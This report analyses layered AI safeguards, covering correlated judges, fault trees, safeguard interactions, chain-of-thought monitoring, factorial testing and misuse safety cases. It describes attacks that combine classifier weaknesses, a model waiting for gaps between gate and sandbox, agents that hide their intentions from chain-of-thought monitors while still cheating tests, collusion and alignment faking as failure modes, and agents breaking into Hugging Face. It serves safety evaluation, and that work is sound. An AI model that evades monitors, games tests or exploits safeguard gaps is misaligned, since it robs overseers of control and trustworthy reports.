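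The choice of how to count escalations mattered most for the OpenAI judge, which escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% with escalations counted as caught and 9.8% with them counted as missed. It also seemed less correlated with the other judges when escalations counted as caught. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the counting rule, and counting escalations as caught always favoured this judge. A company should therefore count an escalation as caught only if the action waits until someone has reviewed it.

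Yang also compared adding rules to a stack of three judges with adding a fourth judge. For each of the four possible trios, he counted the dangerous actions that the trio missed and the new safeguard caught, then summed the counts. The rules caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22 when escalations counted as missed, but the totals were 31 and 21 when escalations counted as caught. He then expanded the rules. The added rules lowered the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that the trios had missed. The company could likewise improve a classifier on its own tests without making the stack safer.

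Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on two of his three collections of actions. When escalations counted as missed, it formed 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers with each of the other judges. This suggests that the overlap does not come only from sharing a developer. Part of it comes from some actions being hard for every judge, but Yang could not determine how much. His estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured difficulty.

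### How far these results reach

The evidence that judges fail together is stronger than the evidence that rules and judges fail independently. The correlations between judges were clear under both ways of counting, and they persisted when Yang collected the verdicts again with fixed model versions. They are also similar to those in an earlier study of seven jailbreak defences, described in a later section. For rules and judges, by contrast, the seven joint misses in 560 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang says only that he detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, and that he did not establish independence.

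The test actions came from Yang's own project, which also developed the rules. The developers had tuned the rules on one collection of actions and patched them after failures on another. On the third collection, which covered areas the rules were not written for, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. Yang also tested the safeguards on 558 risky code snippets from another team. On these, most safeguards missed most cases, and the rules and judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

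People or AI models wrote all the test actions in advance, and nobody adapted them to get past the safeguards. Anyone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Yang warns that companies facing such attackers should not rely on a figure of about two layers.

The judges were chat models, while I and O are classifiers that the company fine-tuned from one base model. The correlation between I and O might be higher or lower than 0.43, so the company would have to measure it. But 0.43 is a useful value for stress-testing the fault tree. If each classifier's overall miss rate stayed at 6%, a correlation of 0.43 would raise C from 0.01 to about 0.026. The tree's total would then rise from 0.0014 to about 0.0029, even if the main model's refusals remained independent of both classifiers.

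On the unauthorised-action pathway, the results give some support for multiplying the failure probabilities of the main model and the gate, since the gate consists of written rules. The support is limited because Yang tested how well models judge dangerous actions, not how often they attempt them.

### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

Nobody can yet run this kind of test for the methods that developers hope will keep much more capable models safe. Dung and Mai instead reasoned about which conditions might defeat them. They chose seven techniques:

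- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model under the supervision of a weaker one.
- Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
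- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide a hard task among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the result.

They then asked which techniques were vulnerable to each of seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing.

| Failure mode | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
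|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the extra cost or lower performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
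| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six weaknesses, and RLHF has five of them, so a developer might gain little protection by combining all three. These are also the easiest techniques to add to current training methods. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because the only weakness they share in the table is dangerous generalisation.

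Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are debatable. For instance, they treat iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but say in the text that it may be prone to both. A shared failure mode also shows only that two techniques could fail under the same condition. It does not give a value for r, because one technique might fail almost every time the condition occurs and the other only rarely.

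Most of these techniques shape how a model is trained, and Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring and other controls around the model. In the example system, RLHF and RLAIF would both contribute to R. Using both might make R fail less often, but the company could not count them as two separate barriers to a harmful request.

### Attackers who combine weaknesses

One objection to all this work is that correlation is the wrong thing to measure when someone is trying to break the stack, because an attacker can deliberately combine unrelated weaknesses. Suppose classifier I misses requests in an unusual encoding and classifier O misses answers written as crossword puzzles. Ordinary users almost never combine the two, so the company might find no joint misses in its tests. An attacker who discovers both weaknesses can send an encoded request for an answer in crossword form. Both classifiers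 miss every time, so their joint miss rate on that request is 1, whatever correlation the company measured.

The attacker might also be the AI model itself. On the unauthorised-action pathway, a model trying to evade its controls could wait for an action that the gate would allow and the sandbox would not contain. This could work even if the two safeguards share no weakness.

The objection is correct that a joint miss rate measured on ordinary traffic cannot bound the risk from adaptive attackers, but a correlated safeguard can still be useful. As long as a new safeguard does not weaken the others, every input that gets past the enlarged stack would also have got past the original one, so adding it can only reduce the attacker's options. Yang's second judge caught half of the dangerous actions that the first had missed, even though the two judges were correlated. An attacker would have to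 search among the remaining half, which might not take much longer if some of those inputs are easy to find.

Overlap also reduces the work an attack takes. If I and O have only separate weaknesses, the attacker has to find one in each and then write a request that exploits both. If they share a weakness from their common base model, the attacker has to find only that one. Ghanem notes that inputs designed to fool one model often fool others with a similar structure. An attacker could therefore prepare the request on a different model descended from the same base, so that failed attempts wouldn't alert the company.

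## Safeguards that change how others work

Safeguards interact when one changes how well another works. For example, if the company makes the output classifier (O) less strict because the input classifier (I) already filters requests, adding I has made O worse. Two safeguards that miss the same case don't necessarily interact, because each may behave exactly as it would alone.

Running the same cases through each safeguard separately, as Yang did, cannot detect an interaction, because the safeguards never run together. (Advice to stack defences often skips even this step and, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out, simply assumes that different defences fail on different inputs.)

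A safeguard can affect other safeguards in at least four ways. It may change the input to a later one, add to human reviewers' workload, lead people to relax another safeguard, or weaken something else a model learned in training.

### Screening, workload and trust

In October 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system that uses a low-compute screen to select what a more careful AI reviewer examines. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the screen consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that read patterns in a model's internal activity. The reviewer examines whatever the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest.

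Suppose the probes flag 90% of harmful activity and the reviewer recognises 95% of the harmful activity it sees, independently of the probes. Without the screen, the reviewer would see everything and miss 5%. With it, the reviewer sees only the flagged 90% plus the random sample, which is a twentieth of the remaining 10%. The system therefore catches 0.95 × 0.905 = 86% of harmful activity and misses 14%, nearly three times as much as without the screen. The random sample barely reduces the misses, but it lets the company estimate how much the probes miss.

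A screen can still be worth having, because monitoring takes a lot of computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) puts the amount at about 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI sets its probes to flag too much rather than too little. It sends its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its employees' coding traffic straight to the reviewer, without using the probes.

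False alarms can do more damage. Suppose the company in the example system sends the answers that O flags to human reviewers instead of blocking them automatically. O flags 94% of harmful answers and produces 100 alerts an hour, most of them false. The reviewers can check 120 alerts an hour and, for simplicity, never make mistakes, so 6% of harmful answers get through. The company then adds a second detector, D, which flags half of the harmful answers that O misses but raises the total to 240 alerts an hour. The reviewers can now check only half of the alerts, and the system releases the rest when a time limit expires. Together the detectors flag 97% of harmful answers, but the reviewers stop only 48.5%, so the miss rate rises from 6% to 51.5%.

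The time limit causes most of this harm. If the system held every unchecked answer, the miss rate would fall to 3%, but users with harmless requests would face long waits. OpenAI has a similar rule, according to Help Net Security. When an alert indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, too many alerts would cause needless pauses instead of missed violations, although tired staff might also start dismissing alerts too quickly.

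Engineers who trust one safeguard can weaken another, even if the two have no technical connection. Suppose they loosen the rules of the gate on actions (G) because they expect the sandbox (S) to contain any mistakes, and the gate's failure probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3. In the fault tree, this triples the probability of both cut sets that contain G. One of them, RGN, includes a failure of the network rules (N), which an intact sandbox does not prevent. The total probability rises from 0.0014 to 0.0017.

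OpenAI drew a similar lesson after its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Its account suggests that a company might discover it relied too heavily on one safeguard only after that safeguard fails, though the account does not establish that confidence in the sandboxes had led anyone to monitor less.

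### Conflicts between machine-learning defences

Researchers began to study interactions systematically with much simpler models. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than 1,000 image classifiers with different protections. One protection was a watermark, in which the owner trains the model to give arbitrary labels to 100 unusual images and can later identify a stolen copy because it gives the same labels. Another was differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence the model, making it hard to tell whether a particular person's data was used.

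Watermarking conflicts with private training because a watermark works only if the model memorises a few odd examples, which private training prevents. Models with only the watermark gave the secret images their secret labels 97% to 99% of the time. Adding private training cut this to between 12% and 36%, depending on the set of images. Szyller and Asokan could restore most of the watermark by exempting the secret images from private training, but then it was unclear whether the model still counted as private. By contrast, a method that identifies stolen models by how they respond to their training data worked when paired with either private training or adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to fool it.

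Szyller and Asokan tested only pairs of defences, and warned that testing larger groups would lead to a "combinatorial explosion". A theory of why defences conflict could reduce the amount of testing needed. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) proposed that many side effects come from changes in how much a model overfits or memorises its training data. It used this idea to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and experiments confirmed them. Such side effects can affect risks that a defence was never meant to address. For example, *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing these side effects, notes that adversarial training can make a model leak more private data.

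*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) turns the theory into a quick check for two causes of conflict. A later defence may overwrite an earlier one's changes, or it may remove a weakness that the earlier one deliberately uses, as when adversarial training suppresses the hidden associations that make up a watermark. On 30 previously untested combinations, the check had a balanced accuracy of 86%, which is the average of its accuracy on compatible and on incompatible combinations. The usual rule of thumb, that defences are compatible if they act at different stages of development, scored 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Duddu and colleagues tested the check on classifiers, not on chat models.

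Language models show the same kind of side effects. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 models trained or edited to reduce one risk, and measured changes in other safety, fairness and privacy risks. Of 166 comparisons, 128 (77%) showed a statistically significant change, and in 83 of those the other risk went up. For four of the cases where the other risk rose, the researchers also gave the original model a similar amount of training on maths problems. The other risk then rose much less or fell, so additional training alone does not fully explain the increases in those four cases.

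Weak tests can miss these changes. After one model learned to suppress harmful content, it complied with direct requests for private information as often as before, but an attack for extracting memorised email addresses succeeded 60% more often.

A company usually adds defences one after another, so the order may matter too. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied pairs of defences in sequence to six small and medium-sized language models. They counted a conflict when the later defence achieved its own aim but partly undid the earlier one, and found 57 conflicts in 144 sequences. On a small Gemma model, training the model to forget specified information undid 70% of an earlier gain in safety. On a larger Gemma model, the same sequence improved safety further. Reversing the order could also turn a conflict into a slight benefit.

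Meng, Chen and colleagues trained each sequence only once, so a single result may be due to chance. But adversarial safety training applied after a fairness defence undid between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain on all six models and with both fairness methods, which is too regular to be chance. The other results varied so much between models that a company could not rely on a published table of compatible defences, and would have to measure its own model after each round of training.

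All of these defences change the model itself, so in the example system they apply to the main model's trained refusals (R), not to the gate or the sandbox. Safeguards outside the model may interfere with it less. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) compares the effects of extra safety instructions and an external guardrail on six AI agents. The instructions changed the scores of three strong models by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.3, too little to show benefit or harm. The guardrail improved all six models. On Claude Opus 4.5, it corrected 30 of 151 failures and left most correct behaviour unchanged.

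### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

Conflicts in training matter most to AI companies when they weaken the safeguard that would have revealed the problem. One such safeguard is a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought. OpenAI's *chain of thought monitoring* describes coding tasks in which an agent had to make a program pass its tests. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning and actions was very successful at flagging attempts to cheat the tests.

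Developers may also want to use such a monitor in training. In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another model) scores each of the model's attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. If the grader lowers the score for reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can raise its score either by cheating less or by no longer mentioning it, and training reinforces either change. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reports that a little training of this kind made agents more capable and better aligned. It also found that with too much, agents learned to hide their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate.

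A hypothetical example shows why the company might not notice. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of sessions and the monitor catches 90% of the cheating, so it flags 0.9% of sessions and misses 0.1%. After training against the monitor, the model cheats in only 0.5% of sessions, but the monitor catches just 40% of the cheating, so it flags 0.2% of sessions and misses 0.3%. The company sees alerts fall by more than three-quarters but doesn't see that undetected cheating has tripled.

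This is why OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines say automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express reported. If the grader sees only the result, the model gains nothing directly by hiding its reasons. *CoT Monitoring* uses the term "monitorability tax" for any improvement the company gives up by not training strongly on the reasoning.

Companies have found the separation hard to maintain. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward calculation during Claude Mythos's training. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI found that it had also exposed reasoning to its graders in some of its training. It published evidence that this had not made the models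 harder to monitor, and an outside reviewer mostly agreed in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

A safety case that relies on the monitor therefore needs evidence about the graders, such as logs of exactly what each one received. Even perfect separation would not be enough. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that other changes in training, data or model size may also make reasoning less revealing, so the company would have to test the monitor again after each such change.

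### When adding a safeguard raises the risk

Several of the simplifications described so far depend on monotonicity, which means that adding a safeguard never raises the risk. A fault tree built only from AND and OR gates is always monotone, because repairing a failed part can never cause the top event. That is why four minimal cut sets could represent all 49 harmful combinations in the example tree.

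The overloaded reviewers break this rule. Here are four figures the company might use for the share of harmful answers that get through once it has added detector D:

| Figure | How the company gets it | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the fault tree | O misses 6%, and D misses half of those | 3% |
| No credit for D, old data | O and the reviewers, measured before D arrived | 6% |
| No credit for D, new data | O and the reviewers, measured with D running | 53% |
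| True rate | O, D and the reviewers, measured together | 51.5% |

Giving D no credit understates the risk more than eightfold with the old data, although it looks like a conservative simplification. It is conservative with the new data, because the measurement includes the burden that D puts on the reviewers. As with the sandbox, the company has to measure the other safeguards while the one omitted from the argument is running, unless it switches that one off.

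The tree also cannot describe what happened with a cut set of failures, because harmful answers get through even though O and D flag answers as intended and the reviewers make no mistakes. An engineer who thought of it could add "the review queue overflows" as a basic event, but would also have to record that D causes the overflow by working. Setting D to "failed", the method that safely gave the sandbox no credit, would then remove the overflow and lower the estimate.

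The company can make parts of its stack monotone by design. It can send every case to every safeguard, regardless of the other safeguards' results, and allow any safeguard to block a case but none to cancel another's block. It can also hold a flagged case until someone has checked it. Under these rules, a new safeguard cannot release anything that the old stack would have blocked, as long as the old safeguards still produce the same results. The company can enforce the rules in code but not this condition, which fails if engineers relax a threshold or training changes the main model.

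### Looking for interactions

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a method for accidents in which every part works as intended. Gutfraind and Bier recommend her approach for finding risks that arise from complexity and interactions in software. The method, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. The engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
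2. They draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what information each controller receives.
3. They look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that could cause harm in some situation.
4. They work out how each of these could come about.

For the third step, STPA provides four prompts. Here they are for a reviewer's command to pause an agent:

| Prompt | Unsafe control action | Possible interaction behind it |
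|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The agent continues with an unauthorised action | False alarms from another detector fill the queue |
| The command itself causes harm | The pause leaves a half-finished repair that exposes a server | A new monitor flags normal repair work |
| The command comes at the wrong time | The pause arrives after the action has taken effect | A slow screening step delays the alert |
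| The command ends too soon | Someone restarts the agent before the investigation ends | Staff trust the sandbox to contain the agent |

STPA can uncover interactions that occur through people and procedures, which automated tests of the model would miss. But it gives no probabilities, and its results depend on what the engineers can imagine.

A factorial test measures interactions directly by switching safeguards on and off in every combination. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did this with two safeguards for AI agents that operate a simulated nuclear power plant: a set of ten guardrails and an AI safety adviser that ran on the same model as the agents. The table covers hostile sessions that began with the plant in normal operation and gives the share that ended with the loss of a critical safety function.

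| Safeguards switched on | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Adviser only | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Guardrails only | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Both | 1.4% | 43.1% |

Each safeguard alone seemed to help both models a little. Together they worked far better than expected for GPT-5.4-mini, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 they were worse than no safeguards. The Haiku adviser approved many requests that the GPT adviser vetoed. The researchers also suspect that Haiku more often wrote its harmful instructions as ordinary prose, which the guardrails could not recognise as actions.

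Each of these figures comes from about 72 sessions, so the rise for Haiku from 33.3% to 43.1% could easily be due to chance. Confirming a rise of that size would take about 380 sessions per setting. When the plant started in a simulated accident, the benefit for GPT-5.4-mini disappeared, with losses in 23.6% of sessions without safeguards and 29.2% with both. The results are a good reason to recheck guardrails with each new model, but they don't prove that guardrails harm any particular model.

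With six safeguards, a full factorial test has 64 configurations. Software testers often use a covering array instead, on the reasoning that most faults need only a few settings to coincide. An array for pairs includes every on-off combination of every two safeguards. There are 15 pairs with four combinations each, and six configurations are enough to include all 60:

| Configuration | R | I | O | G | S | N |
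|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | off | on | on | off | off | off |
| 3 | off | off | on | on | off | on |
| 4 | off | off | off | on | on | off |
| 5 | on | off | off | off | on | off |
| 6 | on | on | off | off | off | on |

For any two safeguards, the table's rows include all four cases: both on, both off, and each one on without the other. Five configurations can cover these cases for at most four safeguards, so six is the minimum here. Covering all 160 on/off combinations of three safeguards takes 12 configurations. The company would run these tests in an isolated copy of the system, and it would need a version of the model without safety training to switch R off.

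Covering arrays suit software that either passes or fails. If two settings together always crash a program, one of the six configurations will crash. A learned safeguard instead has a miss rate in each configuration, which the company can only estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, it needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

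separate requests per configuration. That is about 2,200 for a rise from 5% to 7%, and about 23,500 for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

| Test | Configurations | Requests to detect 5% rising to 7% | Requests to detect 0.1% rising to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 6 | 13,000 | 141,000 |
| All triples | 12 | 26,000 | 282,000 |
| Every combination | 64 | 141,000 | 1.5 million |

With enough requests, the smallest array can show that something is wrong, but it may not show which safeguard is responsible. The input classifier is on only in configurations 1, 2 and 6. If it misses more in configuration 1 than in configuration 2, the cause could be any of R, G, S and N, or several of them together. The company needs further tests to identify the cause.

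A full factorial test separates the causes and can also use its data more efficiently. To study O, the company would switch the other five safeguards on and off in all 32 combinations, with about 140 requests for each combination. Each of the five is on in half of the combinations, so the same 4,400 requests provide 2,200 with it on and 2,200 with it off, and can measure the average effect of each of the five on O. But if I weakens O only when R is also on, averaging over R halves the effect, and detecting it takes about four times as many requests.

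Using the same requests in every configuration can reduce the number needed much further. In the best case, where O still misses everything it missed before plus some new requests, about 400 requests are enough to detect the rise from 5% to 7%.

The company can also rule out some interactions by tracing what each safeguard receives. O reads only the model's answer, and within a single exchange only I and R can affect that answer, because I blocks requests and R changes what the model writes. That leaves four configurations to test instead of 32. The shortcut fails if the model uses a tool before answering, because the gate, the sandbox and the network rules then affect what the answer contains. It also fails over a longer conversation, because a user may word the next request differently after a refusal.

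## Testing the whole stack as one unit

Testing for interactions requires many tests because the company is trying to separate the effect of each safeguard. It can avoid this by leaving every safeguard on, attacking the whole stack and recording how easily harm gets through. For the example system, it then tests one configuration instead of 64. The result reflects any shared weaknesses and interactions that the attacks exposed.

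Testers often measure the effort an attack takes instead of a miss rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed rose from minutes to several hours. AISI has also found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

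A safety case also has to establish whether several hours is enough. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't test what a person could do with it. They also rarely measure what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete argument from measured effort to risk. It treats nearly all the safeguards as one unit, unlike the 2024 framework, also led by Clymer, which divided a deployment into subsystems.

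### Measuring the effort to break the stack

The argument concerns a hypothetical assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm. Its developer uses trained refusals, input and output classifiers, identity checks and account bans. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains its models every day on the jailbreaks it finds. The users of concern are novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. In outline, the claims are:

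- The assistant does not raise the risk of a class of harms above a set limit.
  - It could do so only by helping novices along one particular pathway.
  - If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk from that pathway stays below the limit.
    - The developer corrects the deployment within a month of finding that the risk is rising towards the limit.
    - The tests give a conservative estimate of the risk up to a month ahead.
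    - That estimate is below the limit.
  - The safeguards stay in place and remain effective throughout the deployment.

To support the claim about the tests, experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the pathway. Each member of the red team then tries to obtain the requested information, using any wording and taking the requests in any order. A grader scores each result from 0 to 1, where 1 means the result is as helpful as the answer the model would give without safeguards. The developer plots the number of requests each member has fulfilled against the hours that member has spent evading the safeguards.

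The developer tests account bans separately. If it kept banning its own testers, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be more erratic. In the main test, it therefore tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. To find out how much time to add, a second red team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts adjust that figure for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

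Here is an invented curve for one tester, assuming that a new account takes six hours:

| Requests fulfilled | Hours spent on the other safeguards | Bans so far | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| 10 | 20 | 3 | 38 |
| 50 | 30 | 5 | 60 |

The first request takes the tester 24 hours, but the next 49 take only 36 hours in total because the tester can reuse what worked. An average of 1.2 hours per request would hide this difference.

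Adding the bans back means measuring safeguards separately again, to a small extent. The total assumes that every ban adds six hours, but someone who opens 20 accounts at once might spend much less time on each.

### Turning effort into risk

Sometimes the curve settles the matter by itself. If evading the safeguards takes longer than the time the assistant would save, a novice has no reason to use it. For less clear results, Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model", which estimates how much risk the assistant adds. For any situation,

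risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success.

The average depends on how long novices are willing to keep trying and how likely they are to succeed after that much time. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

Safeguards enter the model as lost time. Suppose a novice with an unsafeguarded assistant would make r requests in r/Q days, where Q is the number of requests per day. If evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days, then

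P(success by day r/Q + E(r), with safeguards) = P(success by day r/Q, without safeguards).

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. In the invented curve, a novice who can spare ten hours a week would need six weeks to get 50 requests answered. Later requests add little, so suppose for simplicity that the safeguards delay every project by a month and a half. With invented chances of success, the model gives:

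| When the novice gives up | Share of novices | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| After 3 months | 30% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| After 6 months | 10% | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Average | | 0.6% | 3.3% | 1.4% |

With ten attempts a year, the unsafeguarded assistant would add 0.27 successes a year, or about one every four years. The safeguarded assistant would add 0.08, or about one every 12 years. If the limit is 0.1 a year, the company can release the safeguarded assistant.

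The conclusion depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose 30% of novices persist for six months and only 40% give up after one month. The safeguarded assistant then adds 0.18 successes a year, well over the limit, although no safeguard has changed. The chances of success are uncertain too. Developers can estimate them with uplift trials, which compare people with and without access to the model. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results depend on who takes part, how long the trial lasts and which tasks it uses.

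Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think it is generally more helpful than no model. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that the developer can make all of them conservative. For example, the model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. If a capable assistant encourages more people to try, the developer has to use the higher number.

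### Responding when the risk rises

Testing before release cannot cover everything that users discover afterwards, so the hypothetical developer keeps its red team working throughout the deployment. The team may search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. If the developer predicts from the tests that the risk will exceed the limit, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

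A month can be fast enough because the risk does not jump as soon as the safeguards fail. Novices still need time to complete their projects. Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly made every safeguard useless, and with their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit. They call the one-month period arbitrary and acknowledge that it would be too long for harms that someone could cause within days, which they leave as an open problem.

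In June 2026, soon after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had to respond to a bypass of some of the model's safeguards. No universal jailbreak was known at release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, but Amazon researchers then found the bypass. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. Because the controls barred foreign nationals and Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality, it suspended access for everyone. It also trained a new classifier, which it says in *Redeploying Fable 5* blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

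Those 18 days would fit within a one-month rule, but the case is a weak test of it. A government order, not an estimate of risk, triggered the suspension. Anthropic also says the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, which less capable models could do as well.

Anthropic has since published a draft scale for judging how serious a bypass is. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it adds up four scores: what the bypass offers beyond public tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Assessors may raise the rating but not lower it. Before rerunning a full risk model, a company could use a scale like this to help decide how quickly to act.

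### The claims that remain

Testing the stack as one unit removes the claims about individual safeguards and how they combine. Clymer and colleagues' argument still depends on nine other claims:

| Claim | Main support | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen pathway adds much risk | Experts' reading of capability tests | The model also helps with a harm that nobody tested |
| The test requests represent what novices would ask for | Experts' judgement | Novices could succeed with only the easiest requests |
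| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | Comparison of the two versions | The test version learns from attacks faster |
| Red-team members are more skilled than novices, have equal resources and try hard | Hiring for skill, pay for each success, no shares in the company | The testers know fewer methods than the public does |
| The model behaves the same in tests as in use | Reasons to think it has no motive or ability to do otherwise | A more capable model recognises the tests |
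| The time added for bans is not too high | A separate red team and experts' adjustments | Attackers open accounts in bulk |
| The uplift model does not understate the risk | Experts' judgement | More novices persist than expected |
| The risk stays below the limit for at least a month after the safeguards collapse | Simulations and experts' judgement | The harm takes only days |
| The developer keeps the safeguards in place and responds in time | Written procedures | The developer delays an expensive fix |

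Adding a seventh safeguard would double the number of possible failure states without making this list longer. However, several of the claims rest mainly or entirely on experts' judgement, which more tests would not replace.

The claim about equal safeguards depends partly on how often the hypothetical developer retrains its models during the test. In deployment, it retrains them once a day. In the test, it also retrains them whenever a tester has fulfilled three requests, because experts judge that a novice could not benefit from more than three a day. If a novice could benefit from ten, the test would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

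The skill of the red team can change the result even more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the choice of testers, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the available tools affect what a red team finds. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how expert guidance affected attacks on four deployed models. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from widely available techniques and another 500 with expert guidance. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields, such as biological weapons.

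| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |

Expert guidance made a universal attack 12 times as likely against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini, although the safeguards were the same.

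Timm and colleagues stress that finding no successful attacks does not show that a model is secure. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random attacks means that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks would succeed. But the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if the 1,000 were a fair sample, as many as 300,000 universal attacks could remain. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

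### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

To save money, a company might test each safeguard separately and calculate the result for the stack. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared such calculations with direct tests. They put seven safeguards around two small open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna and Llama 2, and ran an automated attack for 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included two filters on wording, two probes of the model's internal activity and a guard model, which is a separate classifier that checks requests and answers.

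They distinguish three quantities that researchers often treat as one:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerable behaviours | Attack each safeguard separately, with wording tailored to it | Can an attacker get the same harmful content past each safeguard? |
| Failure on the same input | Give every safeguard identical wording | Do the safeguards miss the same text? |
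| Success against the assembled stack | Attack all the safeguards at once | What gets through in use? |

Suppose one wording of a request gets past the example system's input classifier (I) and another produces an answer that gets past its output classifier (O), but neither gets past both. The request still counts as a shared vulnerable behaviour, even though the classifiers failed on different inputs. Whether the stack would stop a real attacker depends on whether some third wording gets past both.

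For shared vulnerable behaviours, the correlations between safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, close to the 0.43 that Yang found for two AI judges. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Vicuna twice with no safeguards, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.62. The experiment therefore cannot show that the safeguards share weaknesses. Most of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier than others to get the model to answer.

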